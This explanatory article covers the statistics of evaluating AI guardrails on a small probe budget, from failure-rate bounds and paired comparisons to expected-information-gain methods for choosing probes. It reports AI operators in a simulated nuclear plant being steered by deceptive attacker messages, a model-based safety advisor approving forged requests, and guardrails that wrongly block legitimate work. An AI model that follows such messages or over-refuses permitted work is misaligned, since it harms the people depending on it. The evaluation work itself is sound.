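# Choosing informative test inputs for evaluating AI guardrails on a small budget

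## What a guardrail test must establish, and what few probes can show

A guardrail is a safety intervention meant to stop an AI system from behaving harmfully. Many guardrails are filters, in which a small classifier scores the user's request before it reaches the model, or the model's answer before it reaches the user, and blocks anything it scores as harmful. Others are built into the model, for example by training it to refuse certain requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out how a developer should argue that a guardrail works. The developer first states what the guardrail must prevent, then gathers evidence from red-teaming (people trying to break it), fixed sets of test requests or automated attacks.

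In each trial, an evaluator sends a test input, or probe, to the guarded system, and a judge (a person or another model) decides whether the result counts as a failure. Probes usually come from a fixed set of candidate inputs, called the pool. The budget is the number of probes the evaluator can run and judge. The failure rate is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the guardrail fails.

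The budget nearly always covers far fewer probes than the pool contains, so the evaluator has to choose probes either at random or by predicting their results. A surrogate model, which takes little compute to run, predicts each probe's result before the evaluator runs it. An acquisition function uses these predictions to score every candidate, and the scores either rank the pool or set each candidate's chance of selection. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) describes the testing of language models in these terms. Methods that rely on surrogates or judges inherit some of their mistakes.

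### What one judged probe costs

Each probe costs money to run and to judge, and the proportions vary a great deal. Running a chatbot is cheap, but human judging is expensive. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) compares two ways of testing a chatbot on 108 conversations. Two people at 20 dollars an hour, each spending fifteen minutes on every conversation, would cost an estimated 1,080 dollars. Language models that play the user and grade the result cost 0.17 dollars, excluding the cost of running the chatbot itself. At those prices, 200 probes would cost 2,000 dollars with two human judges and about 30 cents with the language models, which is a strong reason to tolerate a machine judge's errors.

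Runs themselves become expensive when the model is an agent, meaning one that carries out long tasks using tools. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, spent about 40,000 dollars on 21,730 runs, a little under two dollars each. In PaperBench, where agents try to replicate machine-learning papers, one attempt at one paper costs about 400 dollars to run and 66 dollars to grade with a cheap judge model. Grading it with a stronger judge would cost about 830 dollars. These benchmarks test capability, but testing a guardrail around an agent requires the same kind of run.

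Language models answer with some randomness, so a request that the system refuses today may get through tomorrow. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is), and treated the majority verdict as correct. A single run agreed with that verdict 92.5% of the time, and three runs agreed 95% of the time. An evaluator needs several runs to call one particular request safe or unsafe, which multiplies the amount of testing. To estimate an average over many requests, however, a new request is at least as good as a second run of an old one, because the second run averages out only the model's randomness, while a new request also averages out differences between requests.

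Some testers also report getting days instead of weeks with a model before its release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Zhou, Vossler and colleagues note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) that practitioners often assemble as few as 10 to 50 test cases. By that standard, a budget of 200 judged probes is large for a test with expert judges, though it is small for an automated one.

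### A filter, 10,000 requests and 200 probes

In this example, an input filter should block every request in a pool of 10,000 harmful ones. Of these, 9,000 are stated plainly, 900 are paraphrased, and 100 are in a language that developers rarely test. Every miss counts as a failure, even if the model behind the filter would have refused the request. The evaluator can run 200 probes and doesn't know any of the miss rates in the table.

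| Group | Requests in pool | Missed by the filter | Failures in pool | Expected probes among 200 random ones | Expected failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9,000 | 0.5% | 45 | 180 | 0.9 |
| Paraphrased | 900 | 5% | 45 | 18 | 0.9 |
| Rarely tested language | 100 | 40% | 40 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Whole pool | 10,000 | 1.3% | 130 | 200 | 2.6 |

The three groups contribute almost equally to the 130 failures, although the last is a hundredth of the pool.

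An evaluator might want to know at least four things about this filter: its average failure rate, how much difference it makes compared with having no filter, which groups of similar inputs it fails on unusually often (its failure regions), and how likely some very rare failure is. The best 200 probes for answering one of these questions are usually poor for answering another, so the evaluator has to choose the question before choosing the inputs.

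### The average, from random probes

The obvious way to spend the budget is to draw 200 requests, each with the same chance, and report the share that fail. Berrada and colleagues take this uniform sampling as their baseline. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out to the true rate, but at small budgets it varies a lot from one repetition to the next. For failure rate $p$ and $n$ probes the standard error, roughly the typical size of the miss, is

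$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.013 \times 0.987}{200}} \approx 0.0080,$$

or 0.80 percentage points on a rate of 1.3%. (Drawing without replacement from a finite pool takes about 1% off that figure.) In practice the evaluator will see two or three failures. Three would give an estimate of 1.5% and an exact 95% interval from about 0.3% to 4.3%. About one such test in eight would turn up five failures or more, and so report a rate of at least 2.5%. About one in fourteen would turn up none. Halving the standard error takes four times the budget, 800 probes.

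### Clean sheets and very rare failures

The test that finds nothing deserves a closer look, because a clean sheet is easy to over-read. A guardrail with failure rate $p$ gets through $n$ independent probes without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean sheet would have had only a 5% chance:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With $n = 200$ this comes to about 1.5%, so an evaluator who saw no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1.5%. This filter's true failure rate is only slightly below that.

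The formula is the zero-failure case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, the standard exact interval for a proportion. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the interval's lower bound stays at zero until a failure turns up, so plain sampling can leave an evaluator unable to show that a rare failure exists.

Doubling the number of probes only halves the upper bound on the failure rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the bounds for common test sizes. If a guardrail has no failures in 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, the bound is 0.57%. With no failures in 2,100 prompts, the largest suite in Kaur's review, it is 0.14%. Reaching 0.1% takes about 3,000 probes without a failure. A guardrail that fails once in 1,000 requests will pass 200 random probes without a failure 82% of the time, and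 one that fails once in 10,000 will do so 98% of the time.

Kaur also expresses this as odds. If an evaluator is deciding between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, 138 clean probes double the odds in favour of the lower rate. If the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, doubling the odds takes 1,386 clean probes. So 200 random probes provide real evidence about common failures but almost none about rare but catastrophic ones.

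Even these bounds assume that the probes are independent, and test sets seldom are: people write them from templates, and paraphrases of one template tend to pass or fail together. The usual correction divides the number of probes by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of probes per template and $\rho$ the correlation among them. With ten probes per template and a correlation of 0.1, 200 probes carry about as much information as 105 independent ones, and the clean-sheet bound loosens from 1.5% to something near 2.8%. (Kaur warns that putting the corrected number into the exact formula is only a rough guide.)

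The bound also applies only to the distribution the evaluator sampled. If attackers notice that prompts in the rarely tested language get past the filter and all switch to it, the filter's failure rate in deployment becomes 40%. Uniform sampling from the old pool could not rule this out, however large the sample.

### Where the failures are

A guardrail can have high average accuracy and still misjudge most inputs of one kind. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guardrail models on 1,445 prompts. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 91.0% of the prompts from existing benchmarks but only 33.8% of the 145 novel ones. Its accuracy across all the prompts was therefore about 85%.

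The rarely tested language is such a region for the filter. Uniform sampling puts an average of only two of the 200 probes there, and about one time in eight it puts none. Overall, the test has a 45% chance of finding no failures in the worst group. If two probes land there and one fails, the exact 95% interval for the group's failure rate runs from 1% to 99%.

The evaluator decides how small a group is worth finding. Zhou and colleagues define a failure mode as a subgroup that makes up at least a chosen share of the inputs and on which average performance falls below a chosen threshold. If the minimum share is 5%, the rarely tested language is too small to count by itself, but if the minimum is 1%, it is the first group the test should find.

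To learn about a particular group of inputs, the evaluator has to sample it deliberately. Twenty probes in the rare language would find about eight failures and estimate that group's failure rate with a standard error of about 10 points. But oversampling the group makes the raw average wrong. Twenty probes there and 180 spread at random over the rest give 9.6 expected failures, an apparent failure rate of 4.8%, which is nearly four times the true rate. An evaluator who knows each probe's chance of selection can correct this by reweighting the results, but one who chose probes on hunches cannot. Zhou and colleagues accordingly rule out using arbitrary, adaptively chosen cases to test the average.

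### With the guardrail on and off

A developer deciding whether to install a filter cares less about what it misses than about what it prevents. The model behind the filter may refuse most harmful requests unaided. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separate refusals produced by the guardrail from those produced by the model's own training. They find that the guardrail's share ranges from nothing to nearly all, depending on what text it receives. A count of refusals therefore cannot show what installing the guardrail changed, so the evaluator needs a matched baseline, which means running the same probe with the guardrail on and off. The informative probes are those whose result changes between the two runs, because a request that is refused both times or succeeds both times adds nothing to the measured effect.

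Running the same probes both ways also sharpens the arithmetic. Let $A$ and $B$ be the results with and without the guardrail, 1 for a harmful result and 0 otherwise. The variance of the estimated difference is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{n}.$$

If the bare and guarded models are tested on separate random samples of probes, the covariance term is zero and no longer reduces the standard error of the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) both recommend pairing, which means running the same probes on both models, where practical. Suppose 60 of 200 probes succeed against the bare model and 44 succeed against the guarded one, because the guardrail stops 20 that used to work and lets through four that did not. The success rate falls by 8 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.4 points if the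 probes are paired and 4.4 if each model gets a separate sample of 200.

Probes do go the wrong way in practice. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) puts a team of five AI operators, all running on the same model, in charge of a simulated nuclear plant and lets an attacker send them deceptive messages. An attack succeeds if the plant loses a critical safety function. The simulator detects this directly, so measuring the attack success rate requires no judge. Switching on ten guardrail layers cut that rate from 27.1% to 20.2% when the operators ran on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, but raised it from 36.4% to 38.5% when they ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

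Those averages are uncertain. Each rests on about 287 attack sessions, and the attacker wrote new messages each time, so sessions with and without guardrails can't be paired to reduce noise. GPT-5.4-mini's fall of 6.9 points has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which makes it borderline, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rise of 2.1 points has a standard error of about 4 points and is indistinguishable from noise. The contrast is clearer in normal plant operation with an AI safety advisor on the team, where the guardrails took GPT-5.4-mini from 18.1% to 1.4% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33.3% to 43.1%. But this is the most extreme of four such comparisons, with 72 sessions per arm and a single random seed, and Lee and colleagues ask for repeats before anyone relies on the size of the contrast.

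The mechanism makes the finding believable. The guardrail layers appear to act only when an operator issues a recognisable action request or cites a procedure, and Lee and colleagues suggest that Claude Haiku 4.5 more often wrote its harmful steps in loose prose that the layers did not catch. The safety advisor ran on the same model as the operators, and in the logs the Claude version approved many forged requests that the GPT version vetoed. Lee and colleagues conclude that nobody can certify a guardrail independently of the model it wraps. A developer who swaps the model therefore needs to test the new pair.

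Known failures of one model may not carry over to another. Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models. Success rates ranged from 8.7% to 12.1%, but 50 attacks beat at least one model and none beat all four. If the models failed independently, about 55 attacks would be expected to beat at least one model and almost none to beat all four, so an attack's success against one model barely helped predict its success against the others. Some of this may be luck, since each model faced each attack only once.

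### Blocking the harmless

A guardrail test must measure how often harmless requests are wrongly blocked as well as how often attacks get through, because a filter that blocks every request would miss no attacks. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports large effects on both attacks and legitimate work for Progent, a defence that restricts what an agent may do with its tools. Progent cut the success rate of direct attacks from 50.9% to 14.7% on average across fifteen combinations of model and task domain, but the agents' score on legitimate tasks fell from 83.1% to 56.4%. The rate of wrongful blocking also depends on the model, since a defence strict enough for one model blocks too much when used with another.

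*TRACE* (2026) measured both errors for 18 guardrail models and found very different trade-offs. The ShieldGemma models and LlamaGuard-2 wrongly blocked safe content far more often than they missed harmful content. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts (1.83%), while JBShield rejected one. But JBShield used a more permissive detection rule and stopped fewer attacks, so its lower rejection rate does not make it the better guardrail.

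Measuring wrongful blocking requires a pool of harmless requests in addition to the 10,000 harmful ones, preferably including some that sound dangerous but are not. Probes from both pools come out of the same budget of 200. Splitting them evenly gives a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points on the filter's failure rate of 1.3%, and about 1.3 points on a wrongful-blocking rate like Llama Guard's.

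## Expected information gain and how it is estimated

A probe is worth running if its result could change what the evaluator believes about the filter. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring an experiment's worth by the average amount of uncertainty it removes, now called the expected information gain (EIG). The evaluator computes EIG before running the probe, using a surrogate model's predictions of the result. According to *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024), computers half a century ago largely could not calculate such criteria. Most later work on EIG has gone into calculating it.

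### Uncertainty in bits

Entropy is the usual measure of uncertainty. If an unknown quantity $\theta$ can take several values with probabilities $p(\theta)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(\theta) = -\sum_\theta p(\theta)\log_2 p(\theta).$$

A quantity with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit, and one known for certain has an entropy of 0. If a probe fails with probability $p$, its result has entropy $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$.

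Let $y$ be the result of probe $x$. The EIG about $\theta$ has two equivalent forms:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(\theta \mid y, x)\big] = H(y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(y \mid \theta, x)\big].$$

The first form is the average reduction in uncertainty about $\theta$ after seeing the result $y$. The second is the uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty that would remain if the evaluator knew $\theta$. Both equal the mutual information between $\theta$ and $y$, a symmetric measure of how much knowing either one reduces uncertainty about the other. The second form is often easier to compute, because the result may be just a pass or fail, while $\theta$ may be thousands of parameters in a surrogate.

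Suppose an evaluator thinks the guardrail's miss rate in the rarely tested language is either 40% or 1%, with equal odds, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. A single probe in that language would fail with probability 20.5%, the average of the two rates. A failure would raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 97.6% and leave 0.17 bits of uncertainty. A pass would lower that probability only to 37.7% and leave 0.96 bits. The average remaining uncertainty, weighted by the chance of each result, is 0.79 bits, so the probe's expected information gain is about 0.21 bits. The second form, which uses the entropies of the result, gives the same answer.

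| Belief about a group's miss rate | Entropy of one result (bits) | Average entropy if the rate were known (bits) | EIG about the rate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% or 1%, equal odds | 0.732 | 0.526 | 0.206 |
| 40% (5% likely) or 1% (95% likely) | 0.192 | 0.125 | 0.067 |
| 1% or 0.5%, equal odds | 0.0637 | 0.0631 | 0.0006 |
| 50%, known for certain | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows why testing wherever the surrogate is least sure of the result can be a mistake. If a group is known to fail half the time, each result is as unpredictable as possible, with a full bit of entropy, but reveals nothing about the failure rate because the evaluator already knows it. The results might still be useful for another purpose, such as finding out which half fails. Ranking by raw entropy favors this group because, unlike EIG, it doesn't subtract the irreducible noise.

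The third row could describe the plainly stated requests if the evaluator has narrowed their miss rate to either 1% or 0.5%. One probe there is expected to yield less than 1/300 as much information as one in the rare language. For the same reason, by Kaur's figure, it takes 138 clean probes to double the odds in favor of the lower rate.

A single result can also leave the evaluator less certain than before. In the second row, the evaluator is fairly confident that the miss rate is 1%, with an entropy of 0.29 bits. A failure would raise the entropy to 0.91 bits, because the 40% hypothesis would become plausible. The average reduction in entropy over all possible results is never negative.

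The expected gains from separate probes do not add up. Two probes in the rare language together give 0.38 bits, a little less than twice the 0.206 bits from one, because their results partly repeat each other. An evaluator who scored the whole pool once and ran the top 200 would therefore waste probes on near-duplicates, which is one reason to rescore after each result or plan several probes together.

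### Nested Monte Carlo

With two possible miss rates, the sums fit on the back of an envelope. A realistic surrogate has many parameters with continuous values, and the evaluator can only sample settings of them in proportion to how plausible they are. For this purpose it helps to write EIG as an average of log ratios,

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta, y}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid \theta, x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right],$$

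where the numerator is the probability of the result under one particular setting and the denominator is its probability averaged over all settings. The standard estimator, nested Monte Carlo, works as follows:

1. Draw a setting $\theta_{n,0}$ from current beliefs and simulate a result $y_n$ of the probe under it.
2. Compute the probability of $y_n$ under that same setting.
3. Draw $M$ fresh settings $\theta_{n,1}, \dots, \theta_{n,M}$ and average the probability of $y_n$ over them, to estimate the denominator.
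4. Take the log of the ratio, repeat the whole procedure $N$ times and average.

In one line,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \frac{p(y_n \mid \theta_{n,0}, x)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y_n \mid \theta_{n,m}, x)}.$$

Step 3 makes the EIG estimate too high on average. The inner average is correct on average, but the estimator subtracts its logarithm, and the logarithm of a noisy number is too low on average because an underestimate lowers the log by more than an equal overestimate raises it. In the rare-language example, with ten inner draws per result, the estimator would average about 0.225 bits, while the true value is 0.206. Raising $N$ doesn't remove this bias. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2018) reports a test in which the estimate with a fixed $M$ converged at the usual rate, but to a wrong value.

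So the evaluator has to raise both $N$ and $M$, and the total computation is roughly their product, $T = NM$. Rainforth and colleagues show that for smooth functions the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/N + 1/M^2$. For large $T$, the error shrinks fastest when $N$ is proportional to $M^2$, which gives a squared error of order $T^{-2/3}$ and so a typical error of order $T^{-1/3}$. Ordinary Monte Carlo averages have errors of order $T^{-1/2}$. Halving the error therefore takes eight times the computation instead of four, and one more decimal place takes a thousand times instead of a hundred.

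The asymptotic rule for splitting draws is only a rough guide at realistic budgets. On a simple problem with a known answer and ten million draws, Rainforth and colleagues found that the best split was close to 16,000 outer draws with 630 inner draws each. The rule, taken literally, would give about 46,000 and 215.

For choosing the next probe, the upward bias matters only if it changes the order of the estimates. Coons and Huan (2025), in *A Multi-fidelity Estimator of the Expected Information Gain*, repeat an earlier suggestion that the bias may be roughly constant across designs, which would preserve the ranking. In the filter example, the bias varies. With ten inner draws, it is about 0.02 bits for the rare language and exactly zero for the group known to fail half the time. But it rises with the EIG, so it would still leave the ranking unchanged. Random error is the greater danger, because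 the highest of 10,000 noisy scores tends to belong to a candidate that scored high by chance.

### Pass/fail results remove the nesting

The inner loop exists because each simulated result needs its own estimate of $p(y \mid x)$. If there are only two possible results, there are only two such probabilities to estimate, and the same draws can serve for both. Rainforth and colleagues use this to replace the nested estimator whenever the outcomes are few. For a pass/fail probe, let $p_n$ be the failure probability that the surrogate predicts under the $n$-th sampled setting, and $\bar p$ the average of these predictions. Their formula then reduces to

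$$\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}}(x) = h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} h(p_n).$$

Results don't need to be simulated, because the formula sums exactly over both possible results. A small bias remains, this time downwards because $h$ curves the other way, but it shrinks as $N$ grows. The typical error returns to the ordinary $T^{-1/2}$. Rainforth and colleagues confirmed this faster rate on a model from experimental psychology, using a run of ten billion samples as the reference value.

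This saves considerable computation when the evaluator scores a whole pool. With 1,000 sampled settings, scoring 10,000 requests requires 10 million predicted probabilities. Nested Monte Carlo with 1,000 outer draws and 32 fresh inner draws for each would require about 330 million, and an evaluator who rescores the pool after each of 200 probes would repeat that computation 200 times.

Expected information gain is large when different versions of the surrogate make confident but conflicting predictions, and small when they agree. Suppose the evaluator trains four versions, and two predict that a request has a 90% chance of getting past the filter while two predict 10%. The average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each version's prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the expected information gain from testing the request is 0.53 bits. If all four versions predict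 50%, the average and the individual predictions all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain is zero.

Nesting is needed again when results are richer than pass or fail, such as a judge's score on a continuous scale or the full text of an answer. It is also effectively needed when the evaluator plans a large batch, because the number of joint results doubles with every pass/fail probe. Ten probes have 1,024 possible joint results and twenty have over a million, which is too many to sum over for every candidate batch.

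### Learning part of the calculation

For those harder cases, Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues (2019) use variational inference in *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*. They train an approximation that covers all simulated results at once, because nested Monte Carlo wastes effort by starting afresh for each one. The training data are simulated pairs of settings and results, so training requires computation but no real probes.

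One version approximates the posterior, meaning the beliefs about $\theta$ after seeing a result. Call the approximation $q(\theta \mid y, x)$. Then

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\theta,y}\left[\log\frac{q(\theta \mid y, x)}{p(\theta)}\right].$$

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the EIG for any $q$, so the evaluator can train $q$ by maximizing the bound. The bound equals the EIG only when $q$ matches the true posterior for every result. The gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the true posterior and $q$, averaged over results.

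The marginal version approximates the overall distribution of results, $p(y \mid x)$, by some $q(y \mid x)$:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) \le \mathbb{E}_{\theta,y}\left[\log\frac{p(y \mid \theta, x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right].$$

This is an upper bound. The evaluator trains $q(y \mid x)$ by minimizing the bound, which is tight when $q(y \mid x)$ is the true distribution of results.

For the rare-language probe, a crude marginal approximation that assigns a 50% chance of failure yields an upper bound of 0.47 bits. Improving the guess to 25%, near the true 20.5%, lowers the bound to 0.214 bits. An approximate posterior that puts 90% on the higher miss rate after a failure and 40% after a pass, where the correct figures are 97.6% and 37.7%, yields a lower bound of 0.192 bits. An evaluator who computed both bounds would know that the EIG lies between 0.192 and 0.214 bits, apart from sampling error. The marginal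 approximation can always become exact for a pass/fail result, because it is a single probability, but it may never do so when the result is a long transcript.

Both estimators approach their bounds at the fast $T^{-1/2}$ rate, provided the training succeeds. But if the family of approximations is too simple to contain the true distribution, they converge on a biased value. To correct this, Foster and colleagues propose variational nested Monte Carlo, which brings back the inner loop in a more efficient form. The ordinary inner loop samples from all the settings the evaluator considers plausible, most of which make the simulated result very unlikely. Variational nested Monte Carlo instead samples from a learned approximate posterior, which favors settings that could have produced the result, and reweights the draws to correct for this. It gives an upper bound that tightens as the number of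 inner draws grows and becomes exact in the limit. If the approximate posterior is exact, the bound is exact for any number of draws. However, the final stage of refinement proceeds at the slow $T^{-1/3}$ rate.

It is generally easier to approximate whichever of the two distributions has fewer dimensions. A guardrail test usually has a simple result and a complicated surrogate, which favours the marginal version. The marginal bound can't be used directly when the surrogate can generate results but not calculate their probabilities, as with a language model that simulates the guarded system. The posterior version still works because it needs only samples. Foster and colleagues also offer an estimator that learns the missing probabilities, but its estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the EIG.

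The estimators were compared on four design problems at equal computational budgets. In planning the group sizes of an A/B test, nested Monte Carlo had a mean squared error of about 5.0, against 0.02 for the variational posterior and 0.007 for variational nested Monte Carlo. An older method that assumes a Gaussian posterior did better still, at 0.002, but the posterior in that problem is Gaussian. In an experiment on consumer preferences, the variational marginal was best, with an error of 0.003 against 0.16 for nested Monte Carlo. Each figure comes from only five runs, but differences of fifty-fold or more are unlikely to be due to chance.

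Better estimates also led to better experiments. Foster and colleagues simulated a consumer with hidden preferences and tried to infer them by asking one question at a time. Random questions made almost no progress. Questions chosen using nested Monte Carlo did poorly at the start, when uncertainty was widest. Questions chosen using the variational marginal approached the true values faster than either. For an evaluator with only 200 probes, losing the first few dozen to a bad estimate of EIG would waste a substantial part of the budget.

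### Borrowing from a cheaper model

A surrogate may itself be slow, particularly if it is a large language model. Coons and Huan reduce the cost by combining an accurate model with cheaper, less accurate ones. In its simplest form their estimator is

$$\tilde U = \hat U_0(z_0) + \alpha\left[\hat U_1(z_1^*) - \hat U_1(z_1)\right],$$

where $\hat U_0$ is an EIG estimate from the accurate model, $\hat U_1$ is one from the cheap model, and $z_0$, $z_1^*$ and $z_1$ are sets of random draws. Typically the accurate model and the cheap one share a few draws, and the cheap model also runs on many more. If the cheap model's estimate on the shared draws is higher than its estimate on the large set, those draws were probably unrepresentative, and the accurate model's estimate is probably too high as well. The weight $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The bracket averages zero, so the cheap model's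 own errors introduce no bias, however inaccurate it is.

On a one-dimensional benchmark, this cut the variance of the estimate about 8-fold compared with nested Monte Carlo for the same amount of computation, and 20- to 22-fold when the models also shared their inner draws. The larger test involved placing a pressure sensor in a simulated turbulent flow, where the most accurate solver took nearly half an hour per run and the coarsest took two seconds. The variance fell 61- to 70-fold on average over 875 possible sensor positions. This reduction depends on the faster models tracking the accurate one closely, and most of the correlations in the flow problem were above 0.95.

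The estimator doesn't remove the upward bias of nested Monte Carlo, because it has the same average as the nested estimate made with the accurate model. It also doesn't apply directly to pass/fail tests. Coons and Huan's derivation requires that the random noise can be recovered from the result. This is possible when noise is added to a continuous measurement, so the method suits guardrail tests with continuous scores, but a "pass" is compatible with many values of the noise. For pass/fail probes, the simpler formula already avoids the nesting, and the evaluator could use the cheap model to reduce the variance of its second term, which is an ordinary average.

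### Information about what?

All of these estimators require the evaluator to specify $\theta$. It could be the miss rate of one group, every parameter of the surrogate, the results on requests that users will send next month, or which of two explanations of the filter's behaviour is right. The best probe can be very different for different choices of $\theta$. Huan and colleagues give an example in which a substance drifts and spreads across a square from an unknown source, and a single sensor measures it. For locating the source, the best position for the sensor is about a fifth of the square's width from the centre. For predicting the later concentration at a particular spot, the best position is different and depends on the spot.

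A probe cannot give more information about a target computed from the surrogate's parameters than it gives about the parameters themselves. The two amounts are equal when the probe's result depends on the parameters only through the target. For example, if the target is the miss rate for a rare-language group, the result of a probe from that group depends only on that rate. When the result also depends on the parameters in other ways, some of the information is about something other than the target.

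Machine-learning researchers have nevertheless mostly chosen inputs to learn about the parameters. The usual acquisition function is BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), which is the EIG about all the model's parameters. For pass/fail results, it is the formula above with the averaged entropies. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) point out that BALD does not take into account which inputs the model will have to make predictions on. Suppose the filter's pool also held requests in an invented alphabet that no attacker uses, and the evaluator was equally unsure whether the filter misses 40% or 1% of them. If the surrogate has a separate parameter for each group's miss rate, BALD gives a probe in that alphabet 0.21 bits, the same as one in the rare language.

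In their extreme mathematical example, a surrogate has to predict a smooth unknown function between 0 and 1, and an experimenter measures the function at widely spaced points far outside that interval. Each measurement gives about half a bit of information about the function as a whole, so the BALD score grows without limit as measurements accumulate. But as the points move further away, the information they give about the function between 0 and 1 approaches zero.

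Their alternative is the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. The evaluator chooses a distribution of target inputs $x_*$ and asks how much the result $y$ of a candidate probe would reveal about the result $y_*$ on a random target:

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\big[I(y; y_* \mid x, x_*)\big],$$

where $I$ is mutual information. Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021), in *Test Distribution—Aware Active Learning*, trace the idea to the physicist David MacKay, who proposed it in 1992 under another name. They also show that the probe with the highest EPIG is the one that most reduces the model's expected prediction error, as judged by the model itself (which is no comfort if the model is wrong).

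For the filter, suppose the targets are requests drawn at random from the original 10,000. One result in the rare language provides 0.035 bits of information about the result of another request in that language. Such requests make up 1% of the targets, so if the groups' miss rates are independent, a probe in the rare language has an EPIG of 0.00035 bits. A probe in the invented alphabet has an EPIG of zero. The values are tiny because one probe provides little information about one random request, but only their ranking matters when choosing probes.

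The target inputs do not need judged results, which helps when a developer has real user requests that privacy rules forbid sending to a human judge. The evaluator can still use these requests as targets, provided the surrogate can process them, and draw the probes from an artificial pool.

Bickford Smith and colleagues compared BALD and EPIG by training classifiers on the examples each score selected. The first test was an artificial two-class problem with a pool of 100,000 inputs and a limit of 50 labels, repeated 100 times. BALD picked inputs at the far edges of the input space and did much worse than random choice, while EPIG did well. BALD did worse still with larger pools, because they contain more unusual inputs. On three standard datasets, with 300 labels, 20 repeats and two kinds of model, EPIG beat BALD in some cases and matched it in others.

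They then used images of handwritten digits, again with 300 labels. EPIG beat BALD and random choice on a tidy pool and on one where half the digits were ten times as common as the others. The gap was widest when the task was to tell 1s from 7s. The other eight digits were then irrelevant, and they made up four fifths of the pool. EPIG kept its advantage even when the targets were random draws from the pool. These experiments tested training a classifier, and none measured a guardrail's failure rate. But a pool of attack prompts scraped from many sources resembles the cluttered pools on which BALD did worst.

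A simpler fix would be to remove the irrelevant requests from the pool and keep using BALD. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that these requests are hard to identify in advance, because an input can be unlike anything in the target distribution and still share a feature with it. The probe in the invented alphabet might reveal that the filter matches keywords, which would also matter for every paraphrase. If the surrogate represents that connection, EPIG scores the probe higher.

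EPIG takes more computation than BALD. For pass/fail results, BALD needs one pass over the sampled settings, while EPIG needs one for each target input, so with 100 targets EPIG takes roughly 100 times as much computation. Kirsch and colleagues expect its advantage to vanish when most of the learning concerns general features that the model could learn from almost any input, or when the model's design already suits the task so closely that nearly all its parameters matter for the predictions. In their small test on handwritten digits, a variant that evaluates many targets jointly did better than EPIG, perhaps because EPIG averages over targets one at a time.

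An evaluator who wants the average failure rate needs another target, because EPIG concerns results on individual requests. EIG about the average is a legitimate choice, and it has a convenient form when the surrogate is a Gaussian process. But entropy ignores how far apart the possible values are. Suppose the plain requests have a miss rate of 0.5% or 1%, the rare language 40% or 1%, and the paraphrases a known 5%. The pool then contains 91, 130, 136 or 175 failures, depending on which rates are correct. Being unable to tell 130 from 136 adds exactly as many bits of entropy as being unable to tell 91 from 175, though only the second confusion would matter to a developer.

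Huan and colleagues describe the natural alternative of choosing the probe that most reduces the expected squared error of the final estimate. With equal odds on each pair of rates, one probe in the rare language would cut the expected variance of the total by about 10%, and one among the plain requests would cut it by about 0.05%. In this case, the next probe would be in the rare language under either criterion.

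## Sequential design: using each result to choose the next probe

Once the evaluator has run that probe, the scores for the rest of the pool are out of date. Sequential design recomputes them after every result:

1. Fit the surrogate to all the results so far.
2. Score every remaining candidate with the acquisition function.
3. Run and judge the candidate with the highest score.
4. Add the result to the data and return to step 1 until the budget runs out.

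*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) advises updating every parameter of the surrogate in step 1, including those the evaluator isn't interested in. Otherwise the evaluator chooses later probes without using all the information from earlier results.

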